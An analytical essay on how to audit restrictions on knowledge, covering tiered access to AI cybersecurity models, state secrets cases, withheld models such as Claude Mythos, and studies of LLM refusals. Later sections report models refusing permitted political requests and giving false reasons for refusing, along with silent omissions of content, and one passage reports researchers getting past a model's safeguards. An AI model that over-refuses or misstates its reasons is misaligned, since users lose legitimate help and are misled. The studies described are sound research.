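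| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Treatment on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Reviewing and patching code | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises, with a few individual exceptions | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, research into new flaws | Fewer refusals |

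Blue users get fewer refusals on some older models, such as GPT-6 Sol. A freelancer with Blue approval can therefore get more help than the public on those models, but not on the newest one. Someone doing the same job at an approved company can get more help on the newest model if an administrator has switched on the access.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. That last factor probably favours large organisations. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

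### The case for sorting by role

Granting access to knowledge based on a person's role is much older than AI. In the 1520s the Bishop of London licensed Thomas More to keep and read heretical books so that he could refute them, which a total ban would have prevented.

The earlier comparison of harm and loss shows why a company might do the same. In the invented epidemic example, the company should refuse the public because uplift times severity (u × S) is $10 million, while an answer's value divided by the share of askers who mean harm (v ÷ p) is only $500,000. If an answer is worth $500 to a professional, instead of the $5 it is worth to a member of the public, v ÷ p rises to $50 million and the company should answer professionals, even if they are no more honest than anyone else. Refusing everyone would lose that value, and answering everyone would add the public's larger risk for little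 benefit.

This calculation could be wrong for two reasons. People who intend harm have a strong incentive to pose as professionals, so p may be higher among applicants than among the public unless the company checks them. The value of u may also be higher, because a trained virologist with bad intentions can do more with a technical answer than a novice can. Credentials are better evidence that someone has a use for the knowledge than that the use is a good one.

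Biology also needs tiered access. The bird flu board wanted it but had no workable way to set it up. BioTIER's middle tier depends on assistants being able to recognise verified researchers, and Anthropic already reserves its strongest biology models, such as Claude Mythos, for vetted users.

### The case that tiers recreate privilege

According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, an individual who wants access to Daybreak needs an eligible paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and must live in a region where it is available. Gardiner might have recognised some of these requirements. Each requirement relates to the hazard in a different way.

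| Requirement | Connection with the hazard | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Strong. It deters misuse and makes it easier to trace. | People without acceptable documents |
| Physical security key | Strong. A thief with a stolen password still can't get in. | People who can't easily buy one |
| Age of 18 or over | Plausible. Companies can hold adults responsible more easily. | Teenagers who are learning the trade |
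| Paid plan | Weak. Criminals can pay too. | Students, volunteers and people in poorer countries |
| Eligible region | Depends on the reason. OpenAI cites its identity checks and eligibility rules. | Honest defenders in excluded places |
| Approved organisation, for the newest models | Partial. An employer can supervise its staff. | Freelancers and very small teams |

The people left out also protect others. If a volunteer who maintains widely used software can't get help finding its flaws, everyone who uses that software is less safe. A vaccine researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service may be unable to get vetted at all, no matter how good their laboratory is. But an attacker who fails the checks can try a more permissive model, as the operators of one platform did when Claude refused their biology prompts.

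Still, Daybreak differs from the 1543 act in important ways. An apprentice could not apply to become a gentleman, but OpenAI's refusal message tells users that the programme exists and where to apply. The company also publishes most of its requirements. The fair complaint is that some of them concern an applicant's money, location or employer, when the hazard depends on intent and care.

### What makes a sorting rule defensible

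**Access should depend on risk.** An auditor can look for two people who pose the same risk but get different answers, such as a security tester at a bank and a freelance tester with the same client, permission and safeguards. If the AI company says the bank's supervision justifies the difference, it could offer the freelancer an equivalent, such as closer monitoring of how they use the model.

**Anyone who meets the criterion should be given access.** More's licence fails this test because it depended on the bishop choosing him. A company can reasonably limit numbers while it tests a new programme, but it should say so and not suggest that the people left waiting are dangerous. It should look for cheaper ways to meet the same need, such as lending security keys to students or letting a professional body vouch for its members.

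**People should be able to contest a refusal.** This is Daybreak's weakest point. An applicant who fails the identity check may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical problem in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access, so someone who had done nothing wrong could lose it permanently because of OpenAI's mistake.

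Explaining every check would teach impostors how to pass it, but a company could still tell applicants whether the problem was their documents, their country or their stated purpose, and have a second person review disputed cases. An auditor could ask security workers with similar jobs to apply, including independent workers and employees of large firms, in both rich and poor countries. The auditor could then record who was approved, how long it took and what the rejected applicants were told. The figure of thousands of approved defenders would also be more informative alongside the number of people OpenAI turned away.

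## What does the restricting party gain? State secrets and withheld AI models

Individuals who apply for OpenAI's Daybreak programme need a paid plan, so OpenAI also gains subscription revenue from a rule meant to keep attackers out. Most safety rules bring their makers a similar benefit. In the fifth step, the auditor lists what the restricting party gains while the knowledge stays hidden, such as money, publicity, a lead over competitors or freedom from blame, and then asks whether the restriction would exist without those gains.

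Nobody can rerun events to see whether the restricting party would still have withheld the material if it had nothing to gain. An auditor can instead look for dangerous material that the party would gain nothing by withholding, or harmless material that it would gain by withholding, and check what the party did with it.

| | Secrecy benefits the restrictor | Secrecy brings no benefit |
|---|---|---|
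| **Disclosure is dangerous** | Both a sincere and a self-interested restrictor would withhold it | Only a sincere restrictor would withhold it |
| **Disclosure is harmless** | Only a self-interested restrictor would withhold it | Neither would withhold it |

When withheld material is both dangerous and embarrassing, an auditor can infer almost nothing about motive from its secrecy. Material that is embarrassing but harmless is much more useful, and the best-known American state secrets case centered on a document that contained a lot of it.

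### United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber left Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire during the climb, and the plane crashed at Waycross, killing nine of the thirteen men aboard, including three civilian engineers.

Their widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. Government lawyers first answered that Air Force regulations kept such reports confidential. After the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force also argued that the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that he could not hand over the material "without seriously hampering national security", but he offered to let the surviving crew testify about anything unclassified.

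According to *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Louis Fisher's testimony to Congress, the trial judge and later the appeals court gave the government a choice between letting the judge read the report privately and losing the case. The government chose to lose and then appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled in its favour six to three in March 1953. The majority held that if there was a reasonable possibility that military secrets were involved, a judge should not insist on seeing the document, even alone. The widows then settled for $170,000 between them, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

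The Air Force declassified its crash reports in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born*, and one of the engineers' heirs read them in 2000. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages that attribute the crash to poor maintenance and training. The Air Force had not installed the heat shields its own orders required, and nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. The documents mentioned "secret electronic gear" without describing it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Newspapers had already reported in 1948 that the plane carried secret equipment.

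### The attempt to reopen the case

The families went back to court and argued that the Air Force had won in 1953 by fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003. A lower court then dismissed their new suit, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Herring v. United States* (2005).

The government argued that the families had misread the old claim, and that the Air Force had asked to protect the workings of the B-29 as well as the electronic equipment. The appeals court thought this reading was possible. It added that even small details, such as the mission's need for a plane able to fly above 20,000 feet, might have interested a Soviet spy at the time. That was enough to defeat the families' case, because they had to prove that officials had deliberately deceived the judges.

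The defence has some merit, because intelligence agencies do piece together small facts, and an officer in 1950 could not easily tell which ones mattered. But the Soviet Union had flown its own copy of the B-29 in 1947, so it already knew a good deal about the plane.

*Herring* also settled only whether officials had lied, not whether they had needed to hide the whole report. The judge could have answered that second question in 1953 by reading the report privately, an option that Fisher discusses in a later book summarised by the Federation of American Scientists. The Air Force could also have blacked out the references to the mission and handed over the findings about maintenance, which would have been very useful to the widows but of little use to a spy.

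The Air Force would probably have withheld the report even if no money had been at stake, because its regulations already kept accident reports confidential. One sensible reason for such a policy is that mechanics and pilots may speak more freely to investigators if nobody can use their words in a lawsuit. So the Air Force may well have had an honest reason for its secrecy, but it won the case on a different one.

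### Griswold and the Pentagon Papers

Erwin Griswold is one of the few officials who later admitted that a secret they had defended was not worth keeping. As Solicitor General in 1971, he represented the US government when it asked the Supreme Court to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. He told the justices that publication would do grave harm. The government lost, and the newspapers continued publishing.

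In a 1989 article for *The Washington Post*, Griswold wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He had come to believe that officials who classify documents worry mainly about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another".

Griswold's admission is good evidence because it counted against his own past work. But it applies better to the published material than to the whole study, because he could only judge the effects of what people had read. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, kept back the volumes on peace negotiations, and the newspapers didn't print everything he gave them. The legal scholar David Rudenstine, who wrote a history of the case, concluded that the study contained some material that could have caused harm if the newspapers had published it.

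### Rules against pretext

American officials may not legally do what Griswold described. Section 1.7 of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by Barack Obama, bans classifying information in order to

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error,
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency,
- restrain competition, or
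- delay the release of information that national security does not require anyone to protect.

Principle 2 of the Johannesburg Principles, which a group of experts drafted in 1995, is similar but also covers effects. It rules out national security restrictions whose "genuine purpose or demonstrable effect" is to protect some other interest, such as a government's interest in avoiding embarrassment. The Global Principles of 2013 take much the same approach.

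These rules are hard to enforce. The Johannesburg Principles are not binding. Under Obama's order, officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, but the rule creates no right that a court could review. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order already contained the same ban on using classification to hide embarrassment and error, and officials have kept overclassifying. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) cites a congressional committee chairman who put the share of wrongly labelled classified material between 50% and 90%. A range that wide is little better than a guess, but few people doubt that the problem is large. In 2016 Tom Blanton told Congress that most of the reforms a federal commission on secrecy had proposed twenty years earlier had never happened (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*).

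Decisions by the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) provide a better measurement. The panel, whose members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, among other agencies, hears appeals from people after an agency refuses to give them a classified document. Since 1996, it has released at least some of the withheld material in roughly two-thirds of the documents it has ruled on.

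People choose which refusals to appeal, so a two-thirds reversal rate doesn't mean that agencies are wrong two-thirds of the time. Suppose agencies withhold 1,000 documents, 100 of them wrongly. If requesters appeal 60 refusals that look suspicious, and 40 of those are wrong, the panel would overrule the agencies in 67% of appeals, even though only 10% of all refusals were wrong.

Other factors also affect the figure, in different directions. Agencies release many of the easiest documents before anyone appeals, so the panel gets harder ones. Many of the documents are decades old, so an agency may have been right to classify them but slow to release them. The panel also counts a document as released even if the requester gets only a few more lines. The figure is still useful because it shows that officials with full access to secrets, mostly from agencies that classify documents themselves,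 often disagree with the agency that refused. If an AI company published how often it reversed its own blocks on appeal, that figure would have the same bias.

### How courts infer a motive

Judges rarely have direct evidence of an official's motive, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. The US Supreme Court listed kinds of such evidence in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), after a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The court found no proof of a racist motive, but judges still use its list. The list can also be applied to *Reynolds*.

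| Evidence | In *Reynolds* |
|---|---|
| Who bears the effect | The widows lost their award, and the government later paid less |
| Historical background | The government was seeking a broad right to withhold documents whenever it thought this served the public interest |
| Sequence of events | The Air Force raised military secrecy only after its first argument had failed |
| Departures from normal practice | It refused to let the judge read the report, but courts had no settled practice for such claims, and it offered the crew as witnesses |
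| What officials said and wrote | They swore that disclosure would hamper national security, but the report contained little about the secret equipment |

The sequence looks bad for the Air Force, although lawyers often try a second argument when the first one fails. None of these entries would be enough on its own.

The court added a step very close to the auditor's question. If challengers prove that an improper purpose played a part, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without that purpose.

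*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare case in which the Supreme Court rejected an official's stated reason. Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. But internal records showed that Ross had been interested in the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the reason "seems to have been contrived".

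In the same judgment, the court held that the government was allowed to ask about citizenship. Ross lost because he had not given his real reason, and the court sent the decision back to him instead of banning the question. He could have tried again with an honest explanation, but there was too little time before the census forms had to be printed.

Elena Kagan argued that free-speech law works indirectly to expose bad motives, which explains why courts often don't need internal records. She considered it especially suspect for officials to restrict an idea because they dislike it or fear that it threatens their own position. When a law singles out certain ideas, judges demand a strong reason and a close fit between that reason and the law. A government hiding another aim will usually struggle to show both.

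### A bad motive doesn't remove the danger

A company that blocks questions about growing pathogens only because it fears bad press may still be right to block them, since the hazard doesn't depend on the company's motive. The Supreme Court made a related point in *O'Brien* when it noted that if it struck down a law because of what legislators had said about it, Congress could pass the same law again and describe it more carefully.

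Motive isn't the whole question, but it affects how far an auditor should trust the restricting party's evidence. Outsiders often can't check the danger themselves. If the only people who can check it also benefit from secrecy, their assurance is weaker evidence, and the auditor should ask for an independent test.

A gain alone is also weak evidence of a bad motive. Suppose every pretextual restriction benefits the restrictor, and so do 90% of sincere ones. An auditor who starts with a 20% estimate of pretext should raise it only to about 22% after learning that the company benefits. Now suppose the company also withholds harmless material that would embarrass it, as 60% of pretextual restrictors and 10% of sincere ones do. That finding alone would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an auditor shouldn't stop after finding that the company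 benefits.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and declined to release the full version for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers approved, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions from May and the full model in November. The feared harms had not appeared, perhaps partly because other people had built similar models by then.

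OpenAI gained a lot of attention, and it set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement. But it also published a report on the effects of its decision after six months, and ended the restriction once the evidence no longer supported it. That resembles the bird flu board's change of mind more than the Air Force's behaviour. Publicity alone might explain the first announcement, and each new release brought more of it, so the record doesn't rule out a mixed motive. The engineer Chip Huyen thought at the time that the delay did little good because others could easily reproduce the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

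OpenAI was more direct about its motives in 2023. It left the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

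By Sutskever's account, competition alone would have been enough to keep most of those details secret, but it is harder to say whether safety alone would have been. There is a real safety argument for withholding a training method, because publishing it could help careless developers build powerful models sooner. The argument is weaker for a basic description of the training data, which would also have helped outsiders look for bias and copyright problems. An auditor should ask for a reason for each missing detail, because when safety and competition are cited together for all of them, a strong reason for withholding one detail can hide a weak reason for withholding another. Still, OpenAI stated its commercial motive in the report itself, so its motives were mixed and safety was not a pretext.

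### Claude Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only about 50 organisations access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision to restrict access to the model's large increase in capabilities.

Anthropic published much more evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Anthropic's model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. It could also turn flaws into working attacks. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 of them, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

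Critics soon pointed out what Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused the company of using fear to sell its product, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and had itself just restricted a cybersecurity model, but some independent analysts agreed with him. Withholding the model also gave Anthropic close relations with some of the world's largest companies, and would have been convenient if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

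The restriction also had costs. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, promised partners up to $100 million in free use, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. These costs make it less likely that profit alone explains the restriction, but they don't prove sincerity, since companies often spend heavily on marketing.

AISLE, a company that sells AI security, tested whether Mythos was as special as Anthropic claimed. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small, free, downloadable models could detect several of the bugs Anthropic had publicised. If so, the marginal uplift from Mythos was smaller than it looked. But AISLE already knew where the bugs were and gave the models only the relevant code, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs by itself. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security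 firm, told Nolan that finding weak points among millions of lines of code is the hard part.

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, raised a better objection, which was that Anthropic had not published how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Similar models find nearly every real bug but also report plausible, nonexistent ones in correct code. Without Anthropic's figure, outsiders could not tell how much skilled help an attacker would still need. The post nevertheless took Anthropic's decision as a sign that the company was serious. It objected mainly to a private company deciding alone whose software got protection first. The independent developer Simon Willison also found the risk credible and the delay reasonable.

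Later events mostly supported the claim of danger. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The count is Anthropic's own, but its partners include competitors that would have little reason to support a false claim of danger.

The timing of the public release is harder to judge. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough for general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 with added safeguards, at twice the price of its Opus models.

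A cynic would say that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release only until it was ready to sell it. Anthropic had always said that it would release such models once its safeguards were good enough, and it later explained that it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. That work may have been nearly finished on 2 June. Even so, the company should have been able to say what had changed in seven days. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds Anthropic's actions quite understandable for a business, and argues that the cynicism comes from its lofty justifications.

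We can sort Fable 5's filters using the table at the start. The company blocks some requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, where a real danger exists and a block also prevents bad press. It also blocks some requests related to distillation, which is training another model on Claude's answers. Distillation could produce a copy without safeguards, but it could also produce a cheaper competitor. An auditor should therefore ask for separate evidence about distillation, and check whether the filter stops harmless small-scale copying as readily as attempts to copy dangerous skills.

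### When the government holds back a model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

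Anthropic, which had called its model too dangerous in April, was now arguing that officials had overreacted. It had an obvious interest in both positions, but it did offer evidence for the second. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could do the same. If those tests were fair, bypassing the safeguards gave attackers almost no capability they couldn't get from other models.

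The government lifted its order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic admitted that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often.

By Anthropic's account, the new filter mainly blocked help that people could get from weaker models. The company probably would not have built it, or at least not so quickly, if it had not needed to get its product back online. That makes the filter a good example of a safety measure that fails the counterfactual question, even though the company was fairly open about it. The measure could still be justified, because the government may have had evidence that it did not publish, and the filter might stop more dangerous versions of the same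 trick.

OpenAI went through a milder version of this two weeks later. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

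OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI wrote that tests can't cover every use and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The company also objected to government approval becoming normal, arguing that the delay kept good tools from people who defend computer systems.

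OpenAI would have liked to sell the model sooner, so the restriction was probably not a marketing plan. But the company had a strong reason to cooperate, because its rival had just lost a product overnight. OpenAI itself described the limited preview as the best path to a wide release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company made the model public on 9 July after a review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with two cabinet secretaries involved.

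An auditor should also list what the government gained. Officials had time to look for dangerous uses, a legitimate purpose given the model's skills in biology and cybersecurity. They also gained influence over which companies could use a new product first. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a post on the blog werd.io, warns that a government could use such a pause to shape how models describe politics. The post offers no evidence that this happened, and the model came out after only thirteen days. But Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. If the company published a list of these changes, outsiders could check whether each one concerned security. If a preview partner had kept the preview version's answers to political questions, outsiders could also ask the public version the same questions and compare the answers.

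### Fear of liability

The Air Force had money at stake in *Reynolds* because the widows could sue. AI companies also worry about lawsuits, and fear of liability is often hard to separate from concern for safety. The law is partly meant to work this way, since a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it even if it doesn't care about the victims.

People hurt by an AI assistant's answer may be able to sue the company, but people hurt by a refusal usually can't. Suppose that answering one kind of question causes $20,000 of harm a year, and the company has to pay for all of it. The answers are worth $5 million to users, but the company earns only $10,000 from them. People as a whole are far better off if the assistant answers, but the company saves $10,000 if it refuses. The company could describe the refusal as a safety measure because it would prevent real harm.

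Liability may leave companies too relaxed about the worst harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it weigh the full harm of a very large epidemic. A company guided only by its lawyers might therefore be too strict about medical advice and too lenient about pathogens.

An auditor can test for this motive by finding cases where the legal risk changes but the danger stays the same. For example, a business customer may agree to pay for any lawsuit. If the company then removes a filter, legal risk was probably part of the reason for the filter, unless the customer also agreed to supervise its staff more closely. Legal risk also varies between countries. If an assistant gives fuller answers about drug doses where patients find it hard to sue, the company is probably protecting itself, though local medical rules could produce the same pattern.

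## What are people told? Hidden rules and false reasons

People who don't know that a company has withheld something can't ask what it gained from that. The sixth step is therefore to find out what the restricting party tells the people it restricts. An auditor records whether those people can see that something is missing, whether they learn which rule removed it, and whether anyone will listen if they object. Good answers don't justify the restriction, as the Catholic Church's list of banned books shows.

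### An open censor and a secret one

Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index of Forbidden Books* in 1559 to protect the souls of the faithful, and the Church kept some version of it in force until 1966. Anyone could check whether a book was on the list. From 1564 the list came with ten general rules, which banned the works of leading heretics outright but let some other books circulate once an editor had removed the offending passages. Readers could also apply for a licence. The historian Hannah Marcus has shown that Italian physicians used licences to get medical books by Protestants, arguing that the books were useful to medicine.

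Glavlit, the Soviet censorship office founded in 1922, gave its censors a secret list of subjects that nobody could mention in print. The list covered real military secrets, but also plane crashes, crime statistics and the existence of censorship. Authors normally didn't meet the censor. Editors passed on the censor's demands, sometimes as their own literary advice, so an author could get a false reason from someone who knew the true one. Libraries kept banned books in closed collections and left them out of the public catalogue.

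Because the Index was public, its opponents could use it. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, published a version in 1627 as a guide to books worth buying. Critics could also see what the Church objected to. The Church suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth in 1616, and four years later it published the changes it wanted, most of which turned statements of fact into hypotheses. The historian Owen Gingerich examined hundreds of surviving copies and found that owners had corrected most of the copies in Italy but hardly any elsewhere.

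Critics of communist censorship had to wait for leaks to learn its rules. In 1977 Tomasz Strzyżewski, a censor in Poland's Soviet-style system, smuggled hundreds of pages of instructions to Sweden. They included orders to suppress information about health dangers from industry and farm chemicals. The people most at risk could not have challenged those orders, because they didn't know about them.

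Publishing the Index let outsiders find its mistakes but gave them no power to make the Church fix them. Copernicus stayed on the list until the 1835 edition, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun. The Church seldom explained why it had banned a particular book, and authors rarely got a hearing. In 1753 Pope Benedict XIV told the censors to give some Catholic authors a chance to defend themselves, but the censors often ignored him. Licences to read banned books helped professionals and well-connected people much more than ordinary readers.

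### Flyers, limericks and rules that didn't exist

AI companies publish some of their rules, but their assistants also seem to follow unwritten ones. The clearest evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from six companies. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each. It sent every request five times from an internet address in Australia, with the hosting companies' extra safety filters switched off.

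The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The plausible range is wide, from 2.75 to 27, partly because the study covered only ten places. Results also varied widely between models.

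| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the report's text. A separate table on Taiwan contradicts some of them, apparently because several rows are labeled with the wrong model's name, so the overall gap is more reliable than any one model's score.

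Some of the explanations were false. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a rule against targeting world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it made the flyer about Donald Trump five times out of five, and did the same for King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro told a user that it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. The request came from Australia, and those laws don't apply to Google's servers in the United States.

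Other refusals cited the danger to protesters, and the flyer request gives that reason some support because it placed the protest in the country concerned. The protester might well be in Bangkok, where an insult to the king can bring fifteen years in prison, and nothing in the text of the request shows that it came from Australia. The Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants a flyer about China, but its prompts didn't test that case. An auditor could test it by moving the protest to Brisbane and changing nothing else. If the refusals stopped, concern for the protester would be a good explanation. Even for Bangkok, a warning with the flyer would be milder than a refusal, and a Thai protester probably knows more about the risk than the assistant could tell them.

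Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. This is hard to explain by either law or danger, since people in Taiwan can criticise their president freely. Perhaps the model had learned to avoid subjects that are often contentious, whatever the local law.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. Models may have learned the pattern from their training text, developers may have caused it by accident while training them to be cautious, or a company may have restricted the subject on purpose. More than one of these causes can apply. The test used only a few prompts, all in English, and did not cover the apps that most people use. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, which might raise doubts about how the Board treats Meta's rivals, but Meta's own Llama also did badly.

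Training text is a plausible cause. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots. Several AI companies did not immediately reply when Tang's news agency asked them about the Board's findings.

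### Answers that leave something out

When a model refuses a request, users know they haven't got what they asked for. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for less visible omissions in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that displays the reasoning it writes before each answer. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed, asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one, and checked whether the topic's key words appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer.

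Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one of the key words but the answer contained none. Hidden omissions were therefore six times as common as visible blocks. The researchers also gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model to see what answer it would lead to. Compared with those answers, the original answers often lacked words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency".

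The method has weaknesses. An answer can discuss a subject without using the key word, and a second model from the same company may have the same gaps. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics lost all its key words, but with so few topics, that would happen by chance about one time in ten even if harmless topics had the same 11% rate. The comparison of average scores is more convincing, since answers on the sensitive topics kept significantly fewer of the key words found in the reasoning than answers on the harmless topics did.

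In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model most of the questions 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's rate is far above the 1.9% in the other study because Pan and Xu counted short apologies, as well as blank replies, as refusals and asked different questions.

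Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Somebody who had never heard of him would have no reason to suspect censorship. The error might not have been censorship, since models also invent facts about subjects they know little about. But about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked.

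Pan and Xu tested some innocent explanations. Asking in English made only a modest difference to the gap, which suggests that Chinese-language training text wasn't the main cause. The gap was also much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, where the Chinese models should have lagged too if their developers simply had weaker technology or different customers. Censorship rules are the most likely remaining explanation, though Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved it. ChatGLM, released before China's AI rules took effect in August 2023, refused the least of the four Chinese models, but it also came out of a university, which may have made it more open.

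Those rules are public, and they require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A user can read that phrase and still not know which questions a company blocks to comply, so in practice this is closer to Glavlit, whose list of banned topics was secret, than to the Index, which the Catholic Church published.

### Changes that nobody announced

A published rule can also go out of date without anyone saying so. BioTIER's repeated tests found a large change in Claude's biology filter within a week. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a similar system for political and social topics. Roughly every two weeks, it gave models from OpenAI and DeepSeek 3,121 Wikipedia articles and asked them to repeat the text. The articles are public and mostly neutral in tone, so few of them should trigger a refusal.

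In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, with refusals for two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The stated reasons were dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. OpenAI had announced no change. In the same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that let private citizens sue suppliers of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection between the bill and the refusals.

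They also checked whether the rise was random, using the older GPT-4.1, which had started refusing more abortion articles at about the same time. In 100 attempts at each article, GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the main article on abortion 88 times and an unrelated article on skilled workers 0 times. That is good evidence of a stable pattern in GPT-4.1, but the GPT-5 finding still rests on two articles. Reciting an encyclopedia is also an odd task, so a woman who asked GPT-5 that week how medication abortion works might have got a full answer.

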